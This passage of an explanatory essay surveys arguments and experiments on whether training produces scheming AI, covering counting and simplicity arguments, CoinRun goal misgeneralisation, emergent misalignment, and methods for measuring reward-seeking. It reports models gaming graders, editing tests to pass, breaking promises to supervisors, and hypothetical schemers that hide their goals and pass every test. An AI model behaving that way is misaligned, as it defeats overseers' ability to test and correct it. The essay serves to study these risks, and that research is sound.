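functions that fit it perfectly. This is the count kⁿ⁻ᵐ from the no-free-lunch argument, with 19,999 outputs in place of two. A function drawn at random from this set gets any new sum right with probability 1/19,999. The chance that it gets at least five right out of ten is about 8 × 10⁻²⁰, and the share of these functions that are right on more than half of all new sums is roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000.

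In 2022 Ethan Caballero and colleagues trained networks on this task, and the networks generalised. The experiments with poisoned networks show that this wasn't because networks can't represent the bad functions. So the first three steps of the parody are true and the fourth is false, which means that the inference from "more numerous" to "more likely" isn't valid by itself. The strict argument therefore fails as a proof, though its conclusion about schemers could still be true.

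### Equal weights

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give all of them the same probability. The rule works for dice only because manufacturers make them to land equally often on each face. Someone who applied it to the angle at which a die comes to rest would expect dice to balance often on a corner, and someone who applied it to whether an event happens would give every event a probability of 50%.

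A post from May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, makes the point with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is chosen at random. The puzzle is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

| How to choose the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
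|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | The second point falls in the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | The point is in the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| Choose a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | The midpoint is in the inner circle, which has half the radius and a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

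Each method treats a different quantity as equally likely to take any value, so the three answers conflict. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. The toy model with three switches has the same ambiguity, because "output equals input" is one of two functions but only one of eight settings.

The same thing happens with schemers. Equal weight on each of Carlsmith's four kinds of system gives schemers 25%, and equal weight on each individual goal gives them nearly 100%. (Carlsmith's own estimate of 25% doesn't come from this division.)

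The philosopher Michael Huemer would keep the principle but apply it only to the variables that explain the others. If an AI system's goal is a separate component that explains its behaviour, this restriction could save the argument about schemers while still rejecting the parody, because one would count goals rather than behaviours. Belrose and Pope reject this picture of goals, which they call goal realism. They think that talk of goals summarises patterns of behaviour, and that training is unlikely to produce a general planner that could be given any goal, because a system specialised for its task is more efficient.

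They add that even an explicit internal objective may not govern what the whole system does. In their example, a hospital planner uses a language model to propose many surgical plans and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With a huge number of proposals, the planner would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it would have no particular tendency to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

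Carlsmith answered that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. A person books a flight to New York because they want to be there and know that the flight will take them. A capable AI system might plan in the same way. But even if a system had a separate slot for its goals, training would determine what filled it. Goal realism therefore makes it clearer what to count, but gives no reason to think that all the possible goals are equally likely.

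### Functions or settings?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had written two papers that use counting arguments about power-seeking, raised a different objection in 2024. Turner said that these arguments count functions but ignore how many weight settings produce each one. A sound version would have to estimate what share of parameter space leads to scheming.

Hubinger agreed that nobody should count functions, but denied ever having done so. He argued that the count must be over algorithms or parameter settings, and that such a count correctly predicts generalisation. He compared a program that fits a straight line to some points with one that memorises them. There are many ways to write the memorising program, since it can do anything away from those points. But there are also a great many ways to write the line-fitting program, because a programmer can add any number of comments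 or useless instructions to the shortest version.

Suppose every program is a one-megabyte file, or 8 million bits. A program that memorises the training data in a table uses half the file, and the other 4 million bits can be anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 such files. A short program that captures the pattern uses 8,000 bits and leaves 7,992,000 free. Files with the short program outnumber the memorising ones by 2^3,992,000 to 1, even though all the files with the short program compute the same function. We would therefore expect the learner to generalise if we count files, but to overfit if we count functions.

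This reply succeeds against the parody, because if the argument for scheming counts parameter settings, it isn't refuted when a count of functions fails. But Hubinger also agreed that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do the count effectively, and said he had no airtight proof that deception is likely. Turner answered that Hubinger's earlier arguments then can't have rested on such a count. Hubinger had often reasoned about programs instead, using something like Solomonoff's prior. Turner thought this was even weaker than counting functions, which at least have something to do with neural networks. Belrose denied that such a framework is "the proper formalism" for neural networks.

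Step 3 also no longer looks obvious when the count is over weight settings instead of functions. There are clearly more long-term goals than goals about coins in one game, but the claim that more weight settings produce schemers is empirical, as Belrose pointed out, and could easily be false. Belrose suggested making the count with a Gaussian process that approximates a wide network. Hubinger liked the idea but warned that it is hard to draw conclusions about a property like deception from such low-level mathematics.

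Another participant in the discussion tried to recover the intuition without a uniform prior. To perform well, a capable network probably makes many internal predictions about the distant future, but it needs only one quantity that closely tracks its reward. If training turned one of these quantities into the system's goal more or less at random, the goal would probably concern the distant future. This argument counts only quantities the network actually computes, rather than every conceivable goal. It still assumes that the system has a separate goal, that it reasons explicitly about how to score well, and that training doesn't favour the quantity most closely tied to reward. The last assumption is doubtful because training responds to reward.

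### What ignorance justifies

Carlsmith also defended the hazy argument by asking what people should believe when they don't know which models training favors. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican and one Indian. Someone who knows nothing about his tastes should think it quite likely that he chose a Chinese one, and would be foolish to feel confident that he didn't. Suppose the city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and Bob went golfing last week. Someone counting venues would have guessed a cinema. That wrong guess is weak evidence about where Bob eats, and Carlsmith thinks the failure of neural networks to overfit is equally weak evidence about scheming.

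Carlsmith added that before anyone had trained large networks, it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously. People reason this way all the time. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and there are no clues, nearly everyone would give each resident about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer. Carlsmith wanted critics of indifference to explain why this reasoning is sensible but the hazy counting argument isn't.

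Belrose and Pope see little difference between the hazy and strict versions of the counting argument. Both spread probability roughly evenly over a set of possibilities, and the hazy version doesn't define the set. By the same reasoning, the existence of "lots of ways" to overfit would have justified concern about overfitting. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

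The 0.1% estimate doesn't follow from their criticism. If counting schemers provides no evidence, removing the count leaves the probability wherever the other evidence puts it. An estimate that low needs positive reasons to think that training disfavours schemers, and their essay covers these only in a short list. Carlsmith also objected that the essay leaves out two arguments about the route training takes. In one, a system picks up a long-term goal early because it happens to go with good performance, and starts scheming once it understands its situation. In the other, turning a system into a schemer is the smallest change that gives it the maximum reward. Both arguments use the premise that many goals lead to scheming, but neither treats training as a random draw from the systems it could produce.

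The hazy argument is a sound warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't establish whether "substantial weight" means 2% or 50%. In the murder case each resident is one suspect, but there is no comparable unit for counting schemers. Carlsmith thinks that direct evidence about SGD's preferences would quickly make the count unimportant. For the absence of overfitting to be evidence of this sort, he argued, generalising networks and honest systems would have to share some property that schemers lack. Consistent behaviour doesn't qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. The most obvious candidate is simplicity, which some people think favours schemers.

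### Are schemers simpler?

The simplicity argument starts from the premise that training favours simple systems. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training can give it a very simple one. An honest system needs the goal its developers intended, which may be complicated. The conclusion is that the simplest high-scoring system is probably a schemer.

Carlsmith complains that discussions of this argument are often vague about what "simplicity" means. It could mean the length of a program that does what the network does, or the number of parameters the network uses to do it. If "simpler" only means "more probable beforehand", the argument is circular. Carlsmith mostly uses the number of parameters, because a network that saves parameters on one thing can use them to earn more reward elsewhere.

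On this measure the saving looks tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to pass as honest. The honest system additionally needs a pointer to the concept that makes it the goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a pointer takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is one part in 20 billion of the model.

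A small share of the model's capacity can still be a large factor in probability, however. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, a 50-bit saving makes schemers 2⁵⁰ times as likely, or about 10¹⁵. In the terms of the one-megabyte files, suppose a schemer saves g bits by leaving its goal unspecified and spends p extra bits on the machinery of scheming. The ratio of schemers to honest systems is then

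2^(g − p).

The comparison therefore depends on whether p is larger than g, not on how either compares with a trillion. Fifty bits is about six typed characters, which is little room for working out that good performance protects a goal and checking when it is safe to stop pretending. But a capable system may already have general planning abilities it could reuse, in which case p might be very small. Nobody has measured either quantity, and real networks don't follow this prior exactly.

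Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, used the same idea to argue that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". A specification that begins "the goal is" and leaves the rest blank is shorter than one that ends in "helpfulness", and many goals can fill the blank. On this view, Belrose and Pope are wrong to think counting predicts overfitting, because a correct count already gives more weight to simple patterns. Byrnes acknowledged that deception takes more computation than honesty, since the system must track both the truth and its story. This makes schemers less likely if training favours fast systems as well as those with short specifications, though Byrnes suspected the effect might be negligible.

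Carlsmith expects the disadvantage of this extra reasoning to outweigh the simplicity advantage. He has two further objections. First, if training searched for the simplest long-term goal, a system trained to collect coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, which seems unlikely. If goals connected with the training task are simpler for the system to adopt, that favours the intended goal and the reward, which are the most closely connected with it. Second, a strong pressure towards simplicity would keep changing a schemer's goal during training. A system that expected this would have less reason to scheme, because its present goal wouldn't survive anyway.

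Belrose and Pope offer evidence that real networks are biased against scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning difficult. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically at a subtle sign that it could escape. Both points are suggestive at most. A language model that answers a question and its negation differently changes its output sharply because of a single word, so a general preference for smooth functions doesn't rule out a sudden change in behaviour.

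Their second parody works less well than the first. They write that an overfitted network could output a constant everywhere outside its training set, and that because constants are simple, a preference for simplicity should lead to overfitting. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a constant isn't simple. A program for this function has to contain the training examples or some way of recognising them, while a program for addition needs neither. A schemer only has to recognise an opportunity, so it doesn't need a list of training examples.

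### Tests that both would pass

The two counting arguments have the same form, but different evidence bears on their conclusions. Giving the network new sums tests for overfitting. A network that had memorised its 992 examples and guessed elsewhere would have about a 1 in 10⁴³⁰ chance of getting 100 new sums right, so a good score practically rules out overfitting.

A schemer would pass that test, and would try to pass anything else it recognised as a test. If an honest system is equally certain to pass, good results don't change how probable a schemer is relative to an honest system, just as the six visible rows in the eight-row example couldn't separate "first input" from the majority vote. The equivalent of the hidden rows, which would separate a schemer from an honest system, are situations in which the system could seize power and get away with it. Developers can't safely create these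 situations, and can't easily fake them for a system that is good at spotting fakes.

This limits what the success of deep learning can show. Belrose and Pope write that networks are strongly biased towards generalising "the way humans want", since otherwise nobody would pay for them. A commenter replied that the networks' bias has nothing to do with what humans want. When a network generalises badly, engineers notice, change the data and retrain it until the result suits them. This works only if they can see the failure, and a successful schemer wouldn't show one.

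Belrose and Pope also argue that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that such systems are aligned "in every sense that matters in practice". This is true if those situations include every opportunity to take power. If such opportunities arise only after deployment, good behaviour in training doesn't show how a system will act when they do.

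Tests can still be useful against schemers because real schemers may be imperfect. Carlsmith notes that before a system understands its situation, training penalises any long-term goal that leads it to sacrifice reward. Later, developers can make scheming harder by putting the system under time pressure or making it write out its reasoning. Such evidence changes the ratio because a schemer and an honest system would respond differently.

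### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers have tested a simpler version of the problem, in which two goals fit the training data equally well and the system isn't hiding anything. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must avoid monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

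During training, an agent could earn the full reward either by getting the coin or by going right. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The agent kept its abilities but applied them to the wrong goal, a failure they call goal misgeneralisation. Since both goals fit the training data, the learner's inductive bias determined which one the agent learned.

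They then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. With only 2% of the levels changed, the agent went for the coin far more often in the tests, and changing more levels helped further. The changed levels are evidence against "always go right", but countless stranger rules still fit, such as going for the coin only in levels that resemble the changed ones. The number of rules that fit therefore can't explain why the agent learned to go for the coin.

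A replication by Rohin Shah and colleagues in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) shows this more clearly. During training, the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level, so an agent could have earned full reward by running there and then looking for the coin. But the agents went for the coin wherever it was, including in parts of the level where they had never seen one.

The same remedy worked less well in a maze, where a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often elsewhere. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and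 shape had predicted the reward equally well, and counting the two features doesn't explain why the agent favoured colour.

Two parts of the same CoinRun agent even had different biases. The critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. It gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to keep going in the same direction. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

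A different learner can resolve the ambiguity as intended. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE trained on the standard levels, then continued training without reward information on levels with the coin elsewhere, and learned to go for the coin. ACE had the advantage of seeing the new levels, so comparing it with an ordinary agent doesn't isolate the effect of their different biases.

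These experiments count against both extremes. The agent did learn the wrong goal when the data allowed it, so good training performance doesn't guarantee the right goal. Adding a little variation to the data often produced the right goal, even though most of the rules that fit were still wrong. But none of the agents understood that they were in training. A schemer would, and it would fetch the coin wherever the developers put it, so moving the coin wouldn't reveal the schemer or train its goal away.

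### Recent versions

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the broader worry that a trained AI may have the wrong goals. Scheming is one possible consequence of wrong goals. On the book's website, they ask why an AI would steer towards anything other than what it was trained for, and answer, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

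A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay objected that the answer proves too much, because there are also many ways to perform well in training as an image classifier or a speech synthesiser, yet these systems work. Language models that learned to follow instructions from English examples can also follow them in other languages. The reviewer cited the 2% result from CoinRun as further evidence that learners don't pick arbitrarily among the rules that fit, but added that none of this makes alignment easy.

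A defender of the argument replied that it does not require equal weights, because under any reasonable guess at how networks weight their solutions, the undesirable ones still far outweigh the desirable ones. If that is right, the conclusion follows, but the defender gave no calculation for this claim. The conclusion then depends on the weights, and the reviewer asked what counting still adds once some possibilities are much more probable than others.

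In a 2026 discussion of the same question under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one commenter imagined every possible setting of the weights in a transformer with a quadrillion layers. Some would give a superintelligence, but only a vanishingly small share of those would be friendly, and making friendly ones likely would require adding very specific information. The post's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce a creature as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution often produces legs. Training also adds specific information, through data and reward, and the commenter's count describes networks before they receive any of it.

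Google DeepMind said in 2025 that the likelihood of such failures depends on inductive biases. Langosco and colleagues had said much the same about goal misgeneralisation. They argued that almost every complex task has substitute goals that fit the training data, so misgeneralisation depends mostly on whether the model and training method favour one of those goals over the intended one.

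## Which of two available solutions training picks

Researchers can measure which of two solutions a learner favours if they can produce both and compare them. For language models, the best-studied pair comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

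In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) use emergent misalignment as a case study in inductive bias. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. One rule that fits such data is to give bad advice only about medicine, and another is to give bad answers about everything. Counting the functions that fit the data doesn't help to choose between these rules, because almost all of those functions produce gibberish on other subjects. In a pre-registered survey, experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, perhaps because people don't group careless medical advice with plans for world domination.

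### Forcing the narrow solution

Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't confine the bad behaviour to medicine. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and with a smaller share it learned neither general nor medical misalignment well.

Soligo and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere:

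loss = (misfit to the bad medical advice) + c × (divergence from the original model on other subjects).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure used earlier in PAC-Bayes bounds. To compute it, the researchers had GPT-4o turn each medical question, with its good and bad answers, into a parallel example about another subject, such as finance. The penalty only required the new model to give these answers about the same probabilities as the original model did, and didn't reward good financial advice as such.

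| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | about 40% | about 60% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | 0% | under 5% |
| Bad medical advice with the penalty | 0% | up to 65% |

When the penalty strength, c, was low, the model could appear to have no general misalignment, but the misalignment emerged when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. Training had produced a weaker version of the general solution. When c was higher, scaling up the weights did not produce general misalignment. Soligo and colleagues went on to study these narrow solutions.

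The model can therefore represent the narrow solution, and gradient descent can find it with help but otherwise seems to miss it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach other solutions by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong run that kept the model better aligned in general while fitting the narrow data equally well.

### Three comparisons

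Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in three forms, all acting on layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The simplest was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal signals. The other two were adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. One adapter had a single adjustable direction, and the other had 32.

They first measured efficiency, or how well a solution fits the training data for a given size of change to the model. They scaled each set of fine-tuned weights by a range of factors and recorded the loss at each size. The narrow solution typically needed larger weights to reach its lowest loss, and even then its loss was higher than the general solution's. Size matters because fine-tuning starts from the original model, where the change is zero. In linear models, gradient descent from zero ends at the smallest weights that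 fit the data, and a similar bias towards small changes would favour the general solution.

Next they tested robustness by mixing noise into the weights:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where x is the original vector or matrix and y is random and perpendicular to it. If y is as long as x, the result has that length too, so the noise changes the direction of the weights but not their size. With ε = 0.6, for example, x′ = 0.8x + 0.6y. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. A solution that tolerates noise has more room around it in weight space, and in Bayesian theory that room makes a solution more probable.

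For the last comparison, they trained a model to the narrow solution, then removed the penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice. The model reverted to general misalignment, with both the steering vector and the adapters. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually makes its misalignment narrow, but this is less informative because the penalty pushes directly against the general solution, whereas removing it only allows the model to leave the narrow one.

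These results don't isolate inductive bias in the strict sense, because the general solution has a lower loss than the narrow one, and training picks it partly for that reason. But the better fit itself depends on the learner. A steering vector or a small adapter can make only limited changes, and the effect of a small change depends on what the model learned in pretraining. With many more adjustable weights, the narrow solution might fit just as well, and the choice would then depend only on size and robustness.

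### Why the general solution wins

One proposed explanation is that the loss heavily penalises confident errors. A narrow solution needs something like a gate that detects medical questions and switches on the bad advice. Suppose the gate works on 90% of medical questions, where the model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6, and fails on the rest, where the probability is 0.01. A general solution has no gate and gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.541. But its loss, the average of −ln p, is also higher, at 0.92 compared with 0.69 for the general model, because the few failures add so much to it.

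The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the gate fails. Language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and a gate could treat doubtful cases as medical without making the model talk about world domination. A more cautious version of the argument is that training produces poor versions of any policy before it produces good ones. A simple policy becomes good sooner, so it has lower loss for much of the run, even if a perfected gate would do equally well.

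Another reason may be that GPT-4o wrote the bad advice in response to a short instruction asking for subtle misalignment. A model can reproduce such data by behaving as though it had received a similar instruction, and adding "but only about medicine" makes that instruction longer. At least one researcher has also found that changing a model's general manner takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only to users with a password.

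Soligo and colleagues trace the preference to pretraining. They found that the general solution affects the model's behaviour on pretraining text more than the narrow one does. It also changed the model's answers about twice as much, on both medical and general questions. The pretrained model seems to contain a direction in which a small change has a large effect, and fine-tuning moves the model along it. It is still unknown why pretraining makes misalignment such an efficient concept.

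### The challenges of 2026

Later work found that the size of the effect depends heavily on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an attempt to reverse emergent misalignment with good examples. A handful of them seemed to erase it almost at once, but most of that speed came from a difference in response length. When the experimenters evened out the lengths and kept the content, they could misalign and realign models repeatedly. The first result alone would have suggested that the model strongly prefers its original good behaviour.

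Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a rival explanation. In their view, the misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, as ordinary generalisation would. They tested six models and four harmful datasets in 12 combinations. For each of 822 user prompts that could plausibly get an evil answer, they recorded the original model's internal activations and measured their distance from the average activations for the training prompts:

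distance = 1 − cos(angle between the two).

After fine-tuning, another language model scored the answers for evilness from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues similarly found that activations from before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

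The correlation of −0.73 is stronger than it would be for single prompts because it was computed from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. It also comes from the layer where the correlation was strongest, although the pattern held across many layers. In three of the four datasets, the prompts nearest the training data were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. The insecure-code dataset showed no such overlap, so open-endedness can't fully explain the correlation.

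Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data without changing its content. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice. They also reformatted a dataset in which the assistant professes unpopular tastes, such as enjoying out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset also causes misalignment. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

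Format also affected what the models had in common internally. Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction for general misalignment. Li and colleagues compared such directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones:

| Model | Training datasets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
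| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned, so harmful datasets don't all cause general misalignment through the same mechanism. Li and colleagues also reject the popular idea that the model adopts an evil persona. After fine-tuning, evilness fell with distance from the training data, but it didn't when they prompted models to play an evil character.

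Distance in the model's activations helps to predict where misalignment will appear. A question about money may lie close to medical questions, which would explain why fine-tuning affects the answer. But distance doesn't explain why confining the misalignment to medicine takes larger weights and gives a less stable solution. The distance account is compatible with a preference for the broad solution if that solution's effects weaken with distance. However, the new results rule out a single preference that holds for every dataset and format.

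### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, the two solutions are often goals that earn the same reward, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained agents through more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 new environments. It found that salient features drive which goal an agent carries over to a new environment.

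For language models, one of the competing goals can be to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output during training. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intend, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both policies produce the same output, so the training data can't distinguish them.

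Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, separated them by changing what models believe. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, set in a fictional world. In this world the grader might prefer double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on about 9,200 of these documents, and another copy on a matching set with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. For a feature f, such as double quotation marks, the measure is

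gap = (rate of f when the grader wants it and users don't) − (rate of f when users want it and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model's responses favor the grader's preferences. The documents described what each party likes but not how AI models respond, so a model couldn't produce the gap by imitating behavior described in them.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models often recognise such a prompt as a test. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The experiment also needed two parties with conflicting preferences. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style.

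Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each trained to please either the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 percentage points on one feature. On three other sets of tasks, the method showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

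They then tested four checkpoints, copies saved at successive stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with the users, the leadership or EU law. When two of those other parties disagreed, the checkpoints' tendency to favor one over the other changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely learned the documents better, that tendency should have grown too. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on some longer ones.

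Quotation marks are harmless, so they repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
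| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues usually express such gaps as differences in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a percentage has little room to move near 0 or 100. On that scale the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed its behavior little, while learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its promise most of the time. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

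Training that rewards cheating had a related effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that they learned to pass by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on one feature rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training had probably taught them something broader than those tricks.

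The evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. In December 2026, vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo may not have acquired the tendency. But Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. Models also don't always recall the implanted beliefs during a task, and fine-tuning on the documents might change more than the beliefs.

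The method also doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer, which seeks approval to protect some other goal, because both would follow the grader. A capable schemer might even notice that someone had altered its beliefs and then hide its preference.

### Varied training

Højmark and colleagues suspect that reward-seeking grows because it works on almost every kind of task, unlike a trick that works on only one. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as "Trait Selection Decomposition", a way to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues report testing it on several training pipelines and models.

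A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a specific hypothesis, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that involve reasoning about the reward, let r₁ be the average reward of those attempts, and let r₀ be the average reward of the rest. The toy model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

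Under this equation, the log-odds of p grow at the rate r₁ − r₀. If reward-seeking attempts earn 0.2 more than the others, p takes about 23 units of training to rise from 1% to 50%, because ln 99 is about 4.6 and 4.6/0.2 is 23. Meanwhile, the model learns skills specific to each task, which raise r₀ and can close the gap.

In an example with invented numbers, the gap stays at 0.2 until the model has had ten units of practice in an environment, then disappears. If the model trains for 23 units in one environment, reward-seeking stops growing after the first ten, at about 7% of attempts. If the same model instead splits the 23 units evenly across ten environments, and the habit of reward-seeking carries over fully from each to the others, reward-seeking reaches 50% of attempts, because each environment has had only 2.3 units of practice and the gap remains in all of them.

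The result assumes that reward-seeking starts with an advantage and carries over to new environments at least as well as the specific skills do. *Physics of RL* acknowledges several unrealistic simplifications, including that each attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that improving at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker at all. Readers of the post pointed out that arithmetic also works across environments, so varied training should favour useful general skills too. Drives tied to one context might also be easier to learn. The o3 results are compatible with the hypothesis but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run and did not vary the diversity of the training.

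### Scheming as a bias

It is disputed whether "inductive bias" is a useful term for traits as high-level as these. Mitchell's definition is broad enough to cover them, and Soligo and colleagues use the term for the pull towards general misalignment. But scheming isn't a single hypothesis. It is a property that a vast number of hypotheses share, and the learner's bias towards it is a sum,

P(scheming) = Σ P(h) over every h that schemes.

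No known learner has a separate setting for this total, so saying that training is biased towards scheming may only restate that training tends to produce schemers, without explaining why.

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that the current vocabulary for describing language models is probably holding back alignment research, and that a better one would more closely match what happens in training. Betley proposes the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside the model that influences its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. Li and colleagues object to high-level descriptions because they think talk of an evil persona makes an ordinary case of generalisation seem mysterious. They prefer to describe it by its relation to the training data.

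Low-level preferences alone aren't enough to predict what a model will do either. A preference for small changes to the weights favours general misalignment only because pretraining has made a small change in that direction so effective, so someone who knew everything about gradient descent but nothing about the pretrained model couldn't have predicted the result. A high-level description is useful when it comes with a stated range of situations and a measurement, such as the gap between two copies of o3 with opposite beliefs. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on particular kinds of input, because the same model might reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

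Developers can change these preferences through the training data. Rewriting advice as code weakened emergent misalignment, and rewarding models for editing their tests strengthened reward-seeking. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that explicitly permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, so the model no longer has to go against its instructions to earn the reward. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

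Adding situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour worked in CoinRun, but it may not work on a reward-seeker, which can infer what the grader rewards in the new situations and score as highly as a model with the intended goal. Correcting graders that reward the wrong behaviour would remove one source of the reward-seeker's advantage. In the toy model, however, reward-seeking neither spreads nor declines when it earns exactly as much reward as the alternatives, so better graders could stop it from growing without removing what earlier training had already produced.
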